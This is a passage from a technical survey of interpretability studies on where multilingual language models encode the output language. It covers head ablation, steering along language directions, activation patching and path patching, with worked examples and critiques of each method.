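where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on text $x$. The last factor is 1 if the slope is negative, meaning that turning the head down would raise the loss, and 0 otherwise. So the score averages the cases where the head helps and ignores those where it harms. For example, slopes of −0.02 on one text and +0.02 on another give a score of 0.01, although the estimated average effect of removing the head is zero. The estimate also assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from 1 to 0, which it may not.

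Liu and colleagues therefore checked the scores by disabling heads. They first separated out the heads that ranked highly for every language, which they called "language-general". Disabling random heads in Aya-23-8B lowered the average quality score of its summaries from 78.5 to 77.7. Disabling the language-general heads, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 66.2 and made some outputs repetitive or nonsensical.

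They then took the top 2% of heads for each language, excluding the general ones, and measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between nine equally likely tokens.

| Model and language | No heads disabled | Random heads disabled | Top heads for the language disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
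| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Mistral-7B, Vietnamese | 5.14 | 5.20 | 8.91 |
| Mistral-7B, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |

For almost every language, disabling its own heads did the most harm. English had the smallest proportional increase in all three models, perhaps because these models process English with more heads, so disabling a few matters less.

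The high-scoring heads were mostly in the lower layers. Liu and colleagues show them on a map of all the heads but don't give a range of layers, so it isn't clear how many are in the first quarter of the layers.

Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, also disabled heads one at a time in Aya-23-8B, a model from Cohere. (The paper says in one place that the model was trained on 11 languages and in another that it was trained on 23, which matches the model's name.) Naufil tested the model on 500 questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. Some heads affected accuracy only in English, some only in Hindi, some in both and some in neither.

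To finish the project sooner, Naufil tested only the last 12 or so of the model's 32 layers, from about layer 20 (63% of depth). The experiment therefore can't confirm or contradict the finding that language heads are mostly in lower layers. The labels are also less reliable than those of Liu and colleagues. One question is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a head could be labeled "English-specific" because the judge marked one or two answers differently. In Naufil's examples, disabling a head changed which fact the model picked from a passage. For instance, the model still answered in English but said "soluble uranium compounds" instead of "insoluble uranium compounds".

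### Why damage is hard to interpret

A part can be necessary for a language without representing which language is in use. Suppose an early head joins the pieces of split words, and the tokenizer splits Thai words much more often than English ones. Disabling the head would raise perplexity on Thai and barely affect English, so LAHIS would rank it as a Thai head, even though it might do the same thing in every language. This possibility matters for the heads that Liu and colleagues found, because models also assemble words in early layers.

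Any ranking by damage also favours early parts. A head in layer 2 of a 32-layer model can affect the output through 30 later layers, while one in layer 32 can only affect it directly. The slope in LAHIS includes these indirect effects. If a later head detects Thai from words that an earlier head assembles, disabling the earlier head will also disrupt the detection, and both heads will appear important. The damage that Lad and colleagues saw after deleting the first layer is an extreme case.

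The effect of disabling a part also depends on the method. Setting a head's output to zero removes its whole contribution, including any constant amount that later layers depend on in every language. Replacing the output with its average keeps this constant and removes only what varies between inputs. The average has to cover several languages, because an average from French text alone could push the model towards French.

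When disabling parts of a model makes it switch from one fluent language to another, the change is harder to explain as general damage. Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to summarise news articles in five languages, with instructions in the same language as the article, and the model often answered in English. They then disabled 1% to 5% of its attention heads, chosen for their importance to English. The share of summaries in the correct language rose to 100% for all five languages, from 35% for Vietnamese, 67% for Spanish and 78% for Thai. The prompts contained little or no English, so these heads were probably promoting English in the output rather than recognising it in the input.

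Quality scores also rose, from 59.0 to 69.1 for Thai. Some of that increase comes from the change of language alone, since an English summary will not closely match a Thai reference, but the increase does rule out the possibility that the output became nonsense. Liu and colleagues compared this intervention only with the unmodified model, so they don't show that intervening on random heads would have had no effect.

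They also found that the "language heads" influence which part of a prompt the model uses. Their prompts stated two different professions for the same person, each in a different language, and then asked a question in English. Strengthening the heads for the language of the first statement, or disabling those for the second, made the model choose the first profession about 10 percentage points more often.

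A lack of damage is no more conclusive, because other parts may take over from the one that a researcher has disabled.

### Steering along a language axis

Researchers can also push the residual stream along a language direction instead of disabling neurons or heads. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) classified languages with 95–99% accuracy using a single such direction, and steering along it reduced unintended switching between languages. Srivastav tested the approach much more extensively, with over 1.26 million generated texts.

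Srivastav used Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16. To find an axis for English and Chinese, he ran 20,000 pairs of translated sentences from United Nations documents through each model. At every layer, he subtracted the average vector $\mu$ and used principal component analysis to find the 150 directions in which the vectors varied most. From these, he kept the direction $d$ along which the two languages were furthest apart relative to the spread within each language. He used the same procedure for English and Spanish.

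To steer the model, Srivastav moved the vector $h$ along this axis:

$$h' = h + \alpha \Delta d$$

$\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages on the axis, so $\alpha = 1$ moves a typical English vector to where a typical Chinese one is. He tried strengths up to 30 at each layer separately. The prompts were 500 English–Chinese and 100 English–Spanish sentence pairs from FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences. He varied the prompt format and intervened while the model read the prompt, while it wrote, or throughout. For Chinese, he measured the share of Chinese characters in the output, and for Spanish, the probability that a language classifier gave to Spanish.

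Without steering, Qwen answered English prompts with no Chinese characters. Steering at layer 17 (71% of depth) with $\alpha = 3$ raised the share of Chinese characters to 94.9%. Steering in the opposite direction at layer 18 (75%) with $\alpha = 2$ reduced it from 89.0% to 0.3%. Steering by the same amount along a random direction had little effect. At layer 18 with $\alpha = 5$, it produced 2.7% Chinese characters from English prompts, compared with 99.4% for the language axis.

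The effective layers depended on the model, the languages and the direction of the switch:

| Model and switch | Effective layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English to Chinese | 17–23 of 24 | 71–96% |
| Qwen, English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 of 24 | 21–29% and 71–88% |
| Qwen, Spanish to English | 12–17 of 24 | 50–71% |
| Llama, English to Chinese | 4–6 and 11–16 of 16 | 25–38% and 69–100% |
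| Llama, English to Spanish | 4–10 and 14–16 of 16 | 25–63% and 88–100% |

Several of these ranges begin around the end of the first quarter, so a change in or near the early layers can be enough to switch the output language. But in Qwen, the switch from English to Chinese was harder to make in early layers, and especially at layer 12 (50%). There was no such obstacle from Chinese to English, and Llama had no comparable bottleneck. Srivastav suggests, as a guess, that Qwen may be changing from shared meanings to the structure of a specific language at layer 12.

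The final layers were the most sensitive to steering, but steering them was also the most likely to break the output, often making the text repetitive. In Llama's late layers, even steering along random directions shifted the output language somewhat, so the effects there are less specific to the axis.

Some of Srivastav's examples suggest that steering can change the meaning of a reply as well as its language, although he concludes that it preserves the meaning. In one, Qwen's original Chinese reply correctly said that Bob Dylan had received the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. After steering at layer 18, the English reply said he had not. Either the axis contains more than language or steering disturbed other computations.

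### Removing the signal

Srivastav also tried removing the language signal. To do this, he subtracted each vector's component along the axis, measured from the average:

$$h' = h - \left((h - \mu) \cdot d\right) d$$

On Chinese prompts, the intervention had no effect on Qwen's output when Srivastav applied it in the early or middle layers. At the last layer, it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English. In Llama, applying it at the last layer reduced the share from 93.4% to 26%. Srivastav infers that English is the default and that the models need an active signal to write anything else, probably because English dominated their training data.

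The formula makes me-too readings of "removal" risky, however, because $\mu$ is the average over both languages.

Subtracting the component places every vector halfway between the average English and Chinese positions, not at a point without any language. For a typical Chinese vector, this is the same as steering halfway to English. Srivastav also steered English prompts halfway to Chinese ($\alpha = 0.5$) at the same layer, and 98.1% of the output characters were Chinese. So roughly the same point on the axis gave mostly English after subtraction and almost entirely Chinese after steering, which a simple English default doesn't explain. The comparison is approximate, because vectors in chat replies may lie elsewhere on the axis than those from United Nations documents.

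Removing the axis also did not suppress Spanish completely. Srivastav takes this as a sign that the models encode language with some redundancy, across several dimensions. That redundancy would also explain why removing the axis in early layers had no effect on Chinese. Another possible explanation is that later layers recompute the language from the prompt.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested removing more dimensions. They used maths problems in eleven languages to find up to ten directions that best separated the languages' average vectors, and a larger set based on differences between translations of the same problem. They then removed these directions from the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

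Removing the ten directions often made a linear probe trained on the original activations fail. Around the middle of three of the models (51–67% of depth), its accuracy fell from 100% to between 24% and 36%. But a new probe, trained on the edited activations, still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time at every depth tested, including the first or second layer, where the old probe did worst. The information had survived in other directions, so a failed probe doesn't show that an ablation has removed the input language from the activations.

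Punglia and colleagues also examined what such edits do to a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues had proposed in 2025 that language-specific signals interfere with reasoning, and that suppressing them in the middle layers and amplifying them near the output would help. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this means suppression in the 11th to 20th layers (39–71%) and amplification from the 21st onwards (75–100%). Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions and checked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was in the language of the problem:

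| Setting | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Most accurate version (ten directions) | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Best version on both criteria (one direction) | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The most accurate version gained about 3 percentage points but often answered in another language. The one-direction version gained 1.6 points on both criteria combined, though Punglia and colleagues chose it using the same problems they scored it on.

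They then changed only the prompt, not the activations. The problem stayed in its original language, while the worked examples and the cue for the answer were in English or Chinese. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose by 1.78 points with English and 3.42 with Chinese, compared with the 0.94 Zhao and colleagues reported for their intervention. But the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 and 95 points respectively, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported an increase. The two studies used different procedures, and similar gains needn't have the same cause. Still, if accuracy rises after an edit to the "language" directions, that is not evidence that the edit made the model's reasoning independent of language, since it may have moved the model towards English or Chinese.

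The gain didn't require a change of language. When Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples for GLM-Z1-9B but explicitly asked for an answer in the original language, accuracy rose from 70.76% to 74.62% and the share of answers in the right language rose from 94.53% to 97.02%.

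## Swapping whole hidden states between two runs

Activation patching doesn't require a researcher to decide beforehand which neurons, heads or directions represent the language, as steering or disabling them does. The researcher copies the entire residual-stream vector at one layer and position from one run of the model into another, then checks whether the output language changes. The copied vector includes all the information about the language that had reached that position by that layer, however the model encodes it.

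### How a patch works

Suppose two prompts each give five worked examples and then ask for a translation of the English word "cloud". The examples and final label are for French in one prompt, where the answer is *nuage*, and for German in the other, where it is *Wolke*. Both end in the same opening quotation mark. To find out what makes the model write French, a researcher would use the French prompt for the clean run and the German prompt for the corrupted run.

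The researchers first run the French prompt and save the vector at the last token after, say, layer 10. Then they run the German prompt, replace the vector at the same position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now writes *nuage*, the saved vector contained enough information to change the output language. Repeating this at every layer shows at which layers the swap can change the language.

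A common way to put the results on one scale is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $D$ is the logit difference, here the score of the first token of *nuage* minus that of *Wolke*. The effect is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean run's preference. If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. As with the raw logit difference, a middling score can also come from damage: a patch that left the model with no preference between the two words would score 0.5.

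The patch changes one position and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. Call the run that supplies the vector $S$ and the run that receives it $T$. If the patch is at the last position $n$ after layer $j$, the vector there after the final layer $L$ is

$$h_n^{(L)} = h_n^{(j)}(S) + \sum_{k=j+1}^{L} f_k\left(h_1^{(k-1)}(T), \ldots, h_{n-1}^{(k-1)}(T), \tilde{h}_n^{(k-1)}\right)$$

where $\tilde{h}_n$ is the running vector at the patched position. Attention only looks backwards, so the patch can't affect any earlier position. Every layer after $j$ can still read the German examples and the German label.

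An early patch might therefore fail for either of two reasons. The information about French may not have reached the last token yet, or it may have already been there but been outweighed when later layers fetched the information about German again.

### Output language first, then the word

Dumas and colleagues patched between prompts that differed in both the language and the word. For example, they took the vector from a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book" and inserted it into a prompt that asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The patched model could answer with either word in either language, so its answer shows what the patch moved. An answer of *limone* would mean the patch moved the output language but not the word. The researchers counted synonyms as correct and made sure no two of the four possible answers could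 begin with the same token.

They patched the last token of Llama 2 7B at one layer at a time, using 200 pairs of prompts. The model has 32 layers, which they number from 0:

| Patched layer | Depth | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 3–38% | "Lemon" in Chinese (no change) |
| 12–16 | 41–53% | "Lemon" in Italian (new language) |
| 17–31 | 56–100% | "Book" in Italian (new language and word) |

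The second boundary is not sharp. Dumas and colleagues include layer 16 in both of the later ranges and suggest that the word arrives over several layers, from about 16 to 20 (53–66%).

So for about five layers, the last token's hidden state encodes the language of the answer but not yet its meaning. The patched model wrote Italian rather than German, so the patch transferred the source prompt's output language, not its input language. The model could have gotten Italian from the label or from the answers in the worked examples, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

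Patching the last token of the prompt did not produce "book" in Chinese at any layer. The language reaches that token before the word does, so any patch late enough to transfer the word transfers the language too. To get "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues instead patched the last token of the word to translate, replacing its vector at one layer and all later ones. The model gave this answer when they started at any layer from 0 to 15 (up to 50% of depth). The meaning of the answer therefore came from that position, and the output language came from elsewhere in the prompt.

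In another version, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" over five source prompts. These had German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, and asked for answers in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The correct Chinese word became more likely than with a single source prompt, whereas averaging should have garbled the meaning if the model had stored it in a form tied to one language. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. The result also bears on output language, because the model still wrote Chinese although the five source prompts called for five other languages.

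Whether the language or the content of an answer arrives first may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a study of how multilingual models recall facts, in which Fierro and colleagues found that the content arrived before the language.

### Separating the language from the sentence

With single words, it is easy to see whether a patch moved the language or the meaning, but this is harder with whole sentences because a patched translation can improve for either reason. To separate the two, *Language Defaults Before Content* compares several kinds of donor (the vector inserted into the patched run).

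The study uses sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. The researchers inserted the last-token vector from the good run into the bad one. Every prompt contained five example translations and ended with the name of the target language and a colon, so the last token was always the colon. There were 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven pairs, both directions had the same target language, so a patch could only improve the content. Nine pairs had the same source language but different targets, and the other six shared only the meaning of the sentence.

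The matched donor comes from the good translation of the same sentence. It could help because it contains the sentence's meaning, the output language or both. The shuffled donor comes from the good translation of a different sentence, so if it works equally well, the sentence's meaning can't be the reason. The mean donor is the average over all the good translations for that pair, which rules out anything peculiar to a single donor sentence. Averaging shortens vectors, so the researchers scaled the mean back to normal length so that a weak result couldn't be due to size alone.

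For the fourth donor, called mean difference, the researchers kept the original vector and added the average good vector minus the average bad one, much as Srivastav did when he steered along a language axis. If this also works, the effect doesn't depend on erasing the original vector, and a single direction is enough to produce it.

They first applied all four to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. In six of the pairs, the good run wrote English and the bad run wrote another language. These pairs supplied 980 sentences, and in about three quarters of them the other language was Chinese. The researchers compared the patched output with a correct English translation using chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of characters and words two texts share. Before layer 15, no donor raised the score by as much as 2 points. Then all four took effect together:

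| Donor | Gain at layer 15 (44%) | Gain at layer 16 (47%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The researchers changed only one vector, at one layer, before the model wrote its first word. Depending on the pair, 68% to 94% of the outputs ended up in English. The model ran unmodified after the patch, although it then had its own English words to continue from. Which sentence the donor vector came from made no measurable difference, so the patch at these layers transferred the language rather than anything specific to the sentence.

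The content of the sentence began to matter one layer later, at layer 17 (50%). In the pairs with the same target language, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor made it 2.4 points worse. That drop would be expected if the shuffled donor carried the meaning of the wrong sentence.

The researchers also used a multiple-choice reading test. They took hidden states from a run in a language where the model had answered correctly and patched them into a run in a language where it had answered wrongly. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. This test doesn't depend on how a translation is worded, and the change came at the same layer.

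### What "default English" means

*Language Defaults Before Content* describes the signal at layers 15–16 as a default towards English, which the model later replaces with the real target language. Its evidence is that other target languages were much harder to transfer. When the good run wrote a language other than English, fewer outputs changed language, and most of the changes began at layers 22–24 (65–71%). At most 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

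But the patch could only work if the vectors from the two runs already differed at layer 16. If the model had the same English default there whatever the target language, copying the vector from one run to the other would change nothing. So by layer 16, the last token's vector must distinguish a prompt for English from a prompt for Chinese or Russian. The distinction could be as crude as "English" against "not English", with later layers determining the particular language, but even that is information about the output language that depends on the prompt.

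The signal also appears for languages other than English. In the one pair where the good run wrote German, the switch came at about the same depth as for English, so the study groups English with other widely used languages in the Latin alphabet. Dumas and colleagues' result fits this group, since their donor was Italian.

The evidence for the last stage, at layer 24, is weaker than for the other two. The researchers identified the layer where each pair changed using only the outputs that switched language, and for Nynorsk and Ukrainian these were a small minority. At layer 24, the matched donor switched the output between such closely related languages in only 6–7% of cases, compared with 0–3% without a patch. The logit lens gives some independent support. On prompts for Russian, tokens in Cyrillic script had a combined probability of 5–10% up to layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% near the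 end of the model. As with Llama 2, the lens could miss an earlier signal.

The effect of a swap also depends on which language the model would have written without it. If the model is weak in that language, almost any donor can displace it. With Kashmiri, for example, all four donors changed the output at layer 17, even when the new language wasn't English. A language classifier labeled 91.8% of the model's unpatched English-to-Kashmiri translations as Hindi, so the researchers left that pair out of their comparison of when each language switched.

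The three stages came in the same order in two other models:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Other target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 (47%) | 17 (50%) | 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 (56%) | 19 (59%) | 28 (88%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 24 (75%) |

In Qwen, as in Gemma, which sentence the donor came from made no significant difference at the layer where the output switched to English. The stages are less distinct in Llama, where the effect grew gradually from layer 10 to layer 13 (31–41% of the model's depth). By layer 13, the matched donor was also 0.7 points better than the shuffled one, out of a total gain of about 47, so language still came first, but only just. This depth is close to that in Llama 2 7B, where the patch first changed the language at 41%.

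### An early signal that a patch alone doesn't reveal

In both translation studies, patching the last token in the first quarter of the model's layers had no effect on the output language. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues found a usable language signal at the last token in those layers, but only after disabling other parts of the model.

Researchers studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images as well as text and has 36 layers in its language part. They showed it coloured shapes and asked in English, German, French or Chinese what shape the green one was. The model always answered in the language of the question. When they disabled 16 attention heads in the second half of the model, nearly all the German and most of the French answers changed to English, but the Chinese ones stayed in Chinese.

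To find out what kept them in Chinese, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the last token's vector with its average over English questions. They did this with and without the 16 heads:

| Change to runs with Chinese questions | Depth of patch | Answers in English |
|---|---|---|
| Heads disabled, no patch | – | 0% |
| Patch at layer 8, heads intact | 22% | 0% |
| Heads disabled, patch at layer 4 | 11% | 31% |
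| Heads disabled, patch at layer 8 | 22% | 89% |
| Heads disabled, patch at layer 16 | 44% | 100% |

By layer 8, the last token contained a signal that could keep the answer in Chinese. Either this signal or the 16 heads was enough on its own, so the researchers had to remove both to get English. Someone who ran only the experiment in the second row might have concluded that the last token had no information about language at layer 8.

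At layer 4, the signal was weaker or less complete. In a preliminary search with the heads disabled, copying the vector from an English question about the same image, at layer 4 or later, moved the model's scores most of the way from the Chinese word to the English one. Only 31% of the answers changed, possibly because the scores can move a long way without the English word overtaking the Chinese one.

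With the heads intact, an early patch at the last token doesn't change the output language, which agrees with the translation studies. It is still unclear whether translation prompts also produce a hidden early signal. They may not, because the clues to the language are in different places than in chat prompts. In a Chinese chat question, every word points to Chinese, and the model only has to continue in the same language. A rough tally of the words would be enough, and a few layers of attention could bring that tally to the last token.

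A prompt with translation examples contains two languages in similar amounts. A tally would show that both are present but not which one to write next. The model has to connect the final label with the earlier labels and the answers that followed them, which probably takes more layers. If so, the last token's hidden state could contain information about Chinese at an early layer in a chat but only at a late layer in a translation prompt, even in the same model. The studies can't confirm this, since they used different models and neither translation experiment disabled heads while patching.

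In the chat experiment, the question and the answer were also always in the same language, so the early signal might represent the input language rather than the output language.

Dumas and colleagues looked for information in earlier layers at the last token of Llama 2 7B by varying the source prompts and their templates. They concluded that before layer 11 (38%) the vector held information about the format of the prompt but nothing specific to the translation task. Their patches still let later layers attend to the rest of the prompt, so the result is good evidence that the early vector doesn't control the output language by itself, but weaker evidence that it contains no trace of the language.

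### Information at other positions

Even if the last token has no information about language in early layers, some other tokens must have it. Replacing the embeddings at every position would turn one prompt into the other, which would change the output language. Patching one position tests whether that position alone is enough to change the answer.

Gandikota and colleagues give a clear example in their main experiments, although these concern pictures rather than languages. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B for the letter inside a particular shape, with the shapes laid out in a row of panels. Patching the last token at any layer up to 20 (56%) left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. The model had already begun to work out which panel the question referred to, but that information was at the word naming the shape, several tokens earlier, where patches had a weak effect from layer 16 (44%).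 It reached the last token only at about layer 23 (64%).

For translation, the language labels and the answers in the worked examples probably carry the output language. *Language Defaults Before Content* also patched the source sentence in the pairs where both directions had the same source, and this didn't change the probability of the correct translation. So the positions of the source sentence probably don't carry the output language, even though they come after five examples that show it.

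If the clue is spread over several examples, patching any one of them may also fail. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested this with simple tasks that a model must infer from examples, such as putting a word in capitals or repeating it. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, five examples of one task. Then they tried to make it do a second task by inserting vectors from prompts with examples of the second task.

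From layer 4 (14%) onwards, a simple classifier could identify the prompt's task with 100% accuracy from the vector at the last token of the final example. But replacing that vector never made the model do the other task, at any of the 28 layers. Setting it to zero at layer 14 (50%) didn't stop the model from doing the original task either, since the other four examples still demonstrated it.

Cheng and Zhang then replaced the vectors at all the example tokens at once. In 96% of 50 trials at layer 8 (29%), this made the model put words in capitals instead of repeating them. Replacing only the vectors at the example answers worked 94% of the time, and replacing only those at the example inputs worked 0% of the time. Averaged over three pairs of tasks, replacing the vectors at up to 7 of the roughly 19 answer tokens worked in at most 1% of cases, replacing 10 worked in 10%, and replacing all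 of them worked in 90%.

The 96% is for one of the most favourable pairs of tasks. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 pairs, and the individual results they list for layer 8 average about 12%. Only seven pairs reached 50%. The change worked mainly between tasks whose answers had a similar form, and adding a full stop to the answers prevented it. So the vectors at the answer tokens may encode more about the form of the answer than about the task in general.

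The peak at layer 8 is also hard to interpret. For the same pair of tasks, the success rate was 5% at layer 0, 15% at layer 4 and 30% at layer 12 (43%). Cheng and Zhang inserted vectors averaged over ten prompts with different example words. In the first layers, each prompt's vector still largely reflects the individual words, and an average over ten unrelated words may be useless to the model. The low success rates in early layers therefore don't rule out that the examples contain information about the task at that depth.

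None of the tasks involved a choice of language, and the single positions they tested didn't include the last token of the prompt. The 0% therefore doesn't contradict the two translation studies, where patching that token at the middle layers or later did change the output language. But the problem of redundancy also applies to translation. In a prompt with five examples, changing one Chinese answer to Italian still leaves four in Chinese, along with a label specifying Chinese.

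A more direct test for language would take two prompts with the same words to translate but different output languages, and swap the vectors at all five example answers and the labels together. Near the embeddings, the swap should change the output language, because it is almost the same as swapping the answers and labels in the text. At some later layer the swap would stop working, because the information needed would already have reached the last token. That layer would show when the model has finished extracting the output language from the examples, which a patch at the last token can only suggest indirectly.

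## How path patching traces one route at a time

Swapping the vectors at the example answers and labels could show the depth at which the output language has reached the last token, but not which attention heads carried it there. A researcher could patch the output of a single head, but that output stays in the residual stream, where every later layer can use it. If patching a head in layer 3 of 32 turns a French answer into an English one, the result doesn't show whether the head raises the scores of French words directly or many later heads depend on it.

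Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two structures that look identical under ordinary activation patching. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also uses A's output to strengthen or weaken the result. Patching either head changes the output in both cases. To tell the structures apart, a researcher has to change A's output for one recipient and leave it unchanged for all the others, as path patching does.

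### The algorithm

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

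The method needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a sender and a receiver. In this study, the sender is an attention head. The receiver is either an input to a later head or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its output from the corrupted run and hold every other head at its clean output. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps, which rescale vectors between layers, recompute.
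3. Save the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the saved input at the receiver, and let everything after it respond as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run, and average over many pairs of prompts (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the receiver's altered input at the sender's position is

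$$x_r' = x_r + \left(a_s^{\text{corr}} - a_s^{\text{clean}}\right) + \sum_m \Delta_m$$

where $x_r$ is the clean input, $a_s$ is the sender's output and $\Delta_m$ is the resulting change in each MLP between the two. There is no term for other heads, because step 2 holds them fixed. If the receiver is the final residual stream, step 2 already gives the new logits, and their change measures the sender's direct effect. Effects that pass through at least one other head are indirect.

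"Direct" routes here include those that pass through MLPs. This matters for early layers because the procedure can't distinguish a head that writes the information "this is French" into the residual stream from one that copies word fragments, which a later MLP identifies as French. To separate the two cases, a researcher would also have to hold the MLPs fixed or treat one of them as the receiver.

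The available routes also depend on the sender's position. The logits come from the last-token position, so a head that writes at *contraire* in the French antonym sentence has no direct route to the output. A later head has to carry its contribution to the end of the prompt.

The researcher can choose to patch the query, key or value input of that later head. The head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the value is what the head copies. An early language signal could therefore enter through the query and make the later head attend to French words, or enter through the value and become part of what the head copies.

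Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, using the heads from one search as the receivers in the next:

| Heads | Layers of 12 | Depth | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a name to the output | 10–11 | 83–92% | Final residual stream |
| Reduce attention to the repeated name | 8–9 | 67–75% | Queries of the copying heads |
| Detect the repeated name | 1, 4, 6 and 7 | 8–58% | Values of the heads in layers 8–9 |

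So a head in the first layer influences the answer through two later groups of heads, and a search for direct effects alone would miss it. Such a search could just as easily miss an early language head.

Researchers have since applied the same backward search to larger models. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used it on GPT-2 Medium and found that about 78% of the most important heads for the name task also mattered for a question about the colours of objects. The chains can become unwieldy, as in CodeLlama-13B, where *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) traced one task through four groups of 45, 26, 25 and 10 heads.

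### A worked example

Suppose the clean prompt is *Le contraire de "chaud" est "*, which should continue with *froid*, and the corrupted prompt is *The opposite of "hot" is "*, which should continue with *cold*. The French-minus-English logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a gap of 6. A researcher then patches an early head that writes at the last-token position, with these invented results:

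| Patch | Logit difference | Fall | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head, all routes | 1.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Early head to one later head | 2.2 | 1.8 | 30% |
| Early head directly to the output | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10% |

Half of the gap depends on the early head. Most of that half depends on the early head's route through the later head, and only a small part depends on its route to the output that passes through no other head. These two routes add up to 40% of the gap, so they leave 10 of the early head's 50 percentage points unaccounted for.

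This remainder may come from routes through other heads, or from longer routes through the same later head, where the early head first changes a head in between. The 30% excludes these longer routes because step 2 holds the head in between at its clean output. The remainder could also be the sum of opposing effects, such as 25% through some routes and −15% through others. In the last two layers of GPT-2 small (92% and 100% of depth), Wang and colleagues found two heads that lowered the score of the right name relative to the wrong one.

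But the subtraction that gives 10% assumes that the effects of separate routes add up, which isn't always true in a non-linear model. Imagine that an MLP adds 2 points to the French word if it gets a signal from either of two routes. Corrupting either route alone changes nothing, but corrupting both removes the 2 points. If the MLP needed both signals, corrupting either route alone would remove the 2 points, and so would corrupting both. The separate effects would then add up to twice the joint effect.

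The researcher could check this by patching both known routes together. A logit difference of 1.6 would mean that their effects add up and the remaining 10% probably comes from other routes. A difference of 1.0 would mean that the two routes account for the whole effect and the missing 10% came from their interaction.

Other heads can also compensate for a damaged one. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three of the main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Path patching holds those other heads at their clean outputs when it measures a direct effect, so they can't compensate. The direct effects of a set of heads can therefore add up to more than the damage from removing them.

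The shares also depend on the direction of the patch. The example puts English information into a French run, so it measures what is necessary for the French answer. Putting French information into the English run would measure what is sufficient to produce French. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two results can differ completely. If either of two parts is sufficient, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. If both are necessary, corrupting one removes the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Gandikota and colleagues' Chinese answers resemble the first case, because either an early signal or a group of later heads could keep them in Chinese.

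### Testing a whole set of routes

Wang and colleagues corrupted a route and checked whether the model's output got worse. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to test a complete explanation. They listed all the routes thought to matter, corrupted everything else and checked whether the output stayed the same.

To do this, they give each route its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, the output becomes

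$$y = f_1\left(f_0(x_3) + x_2\right) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

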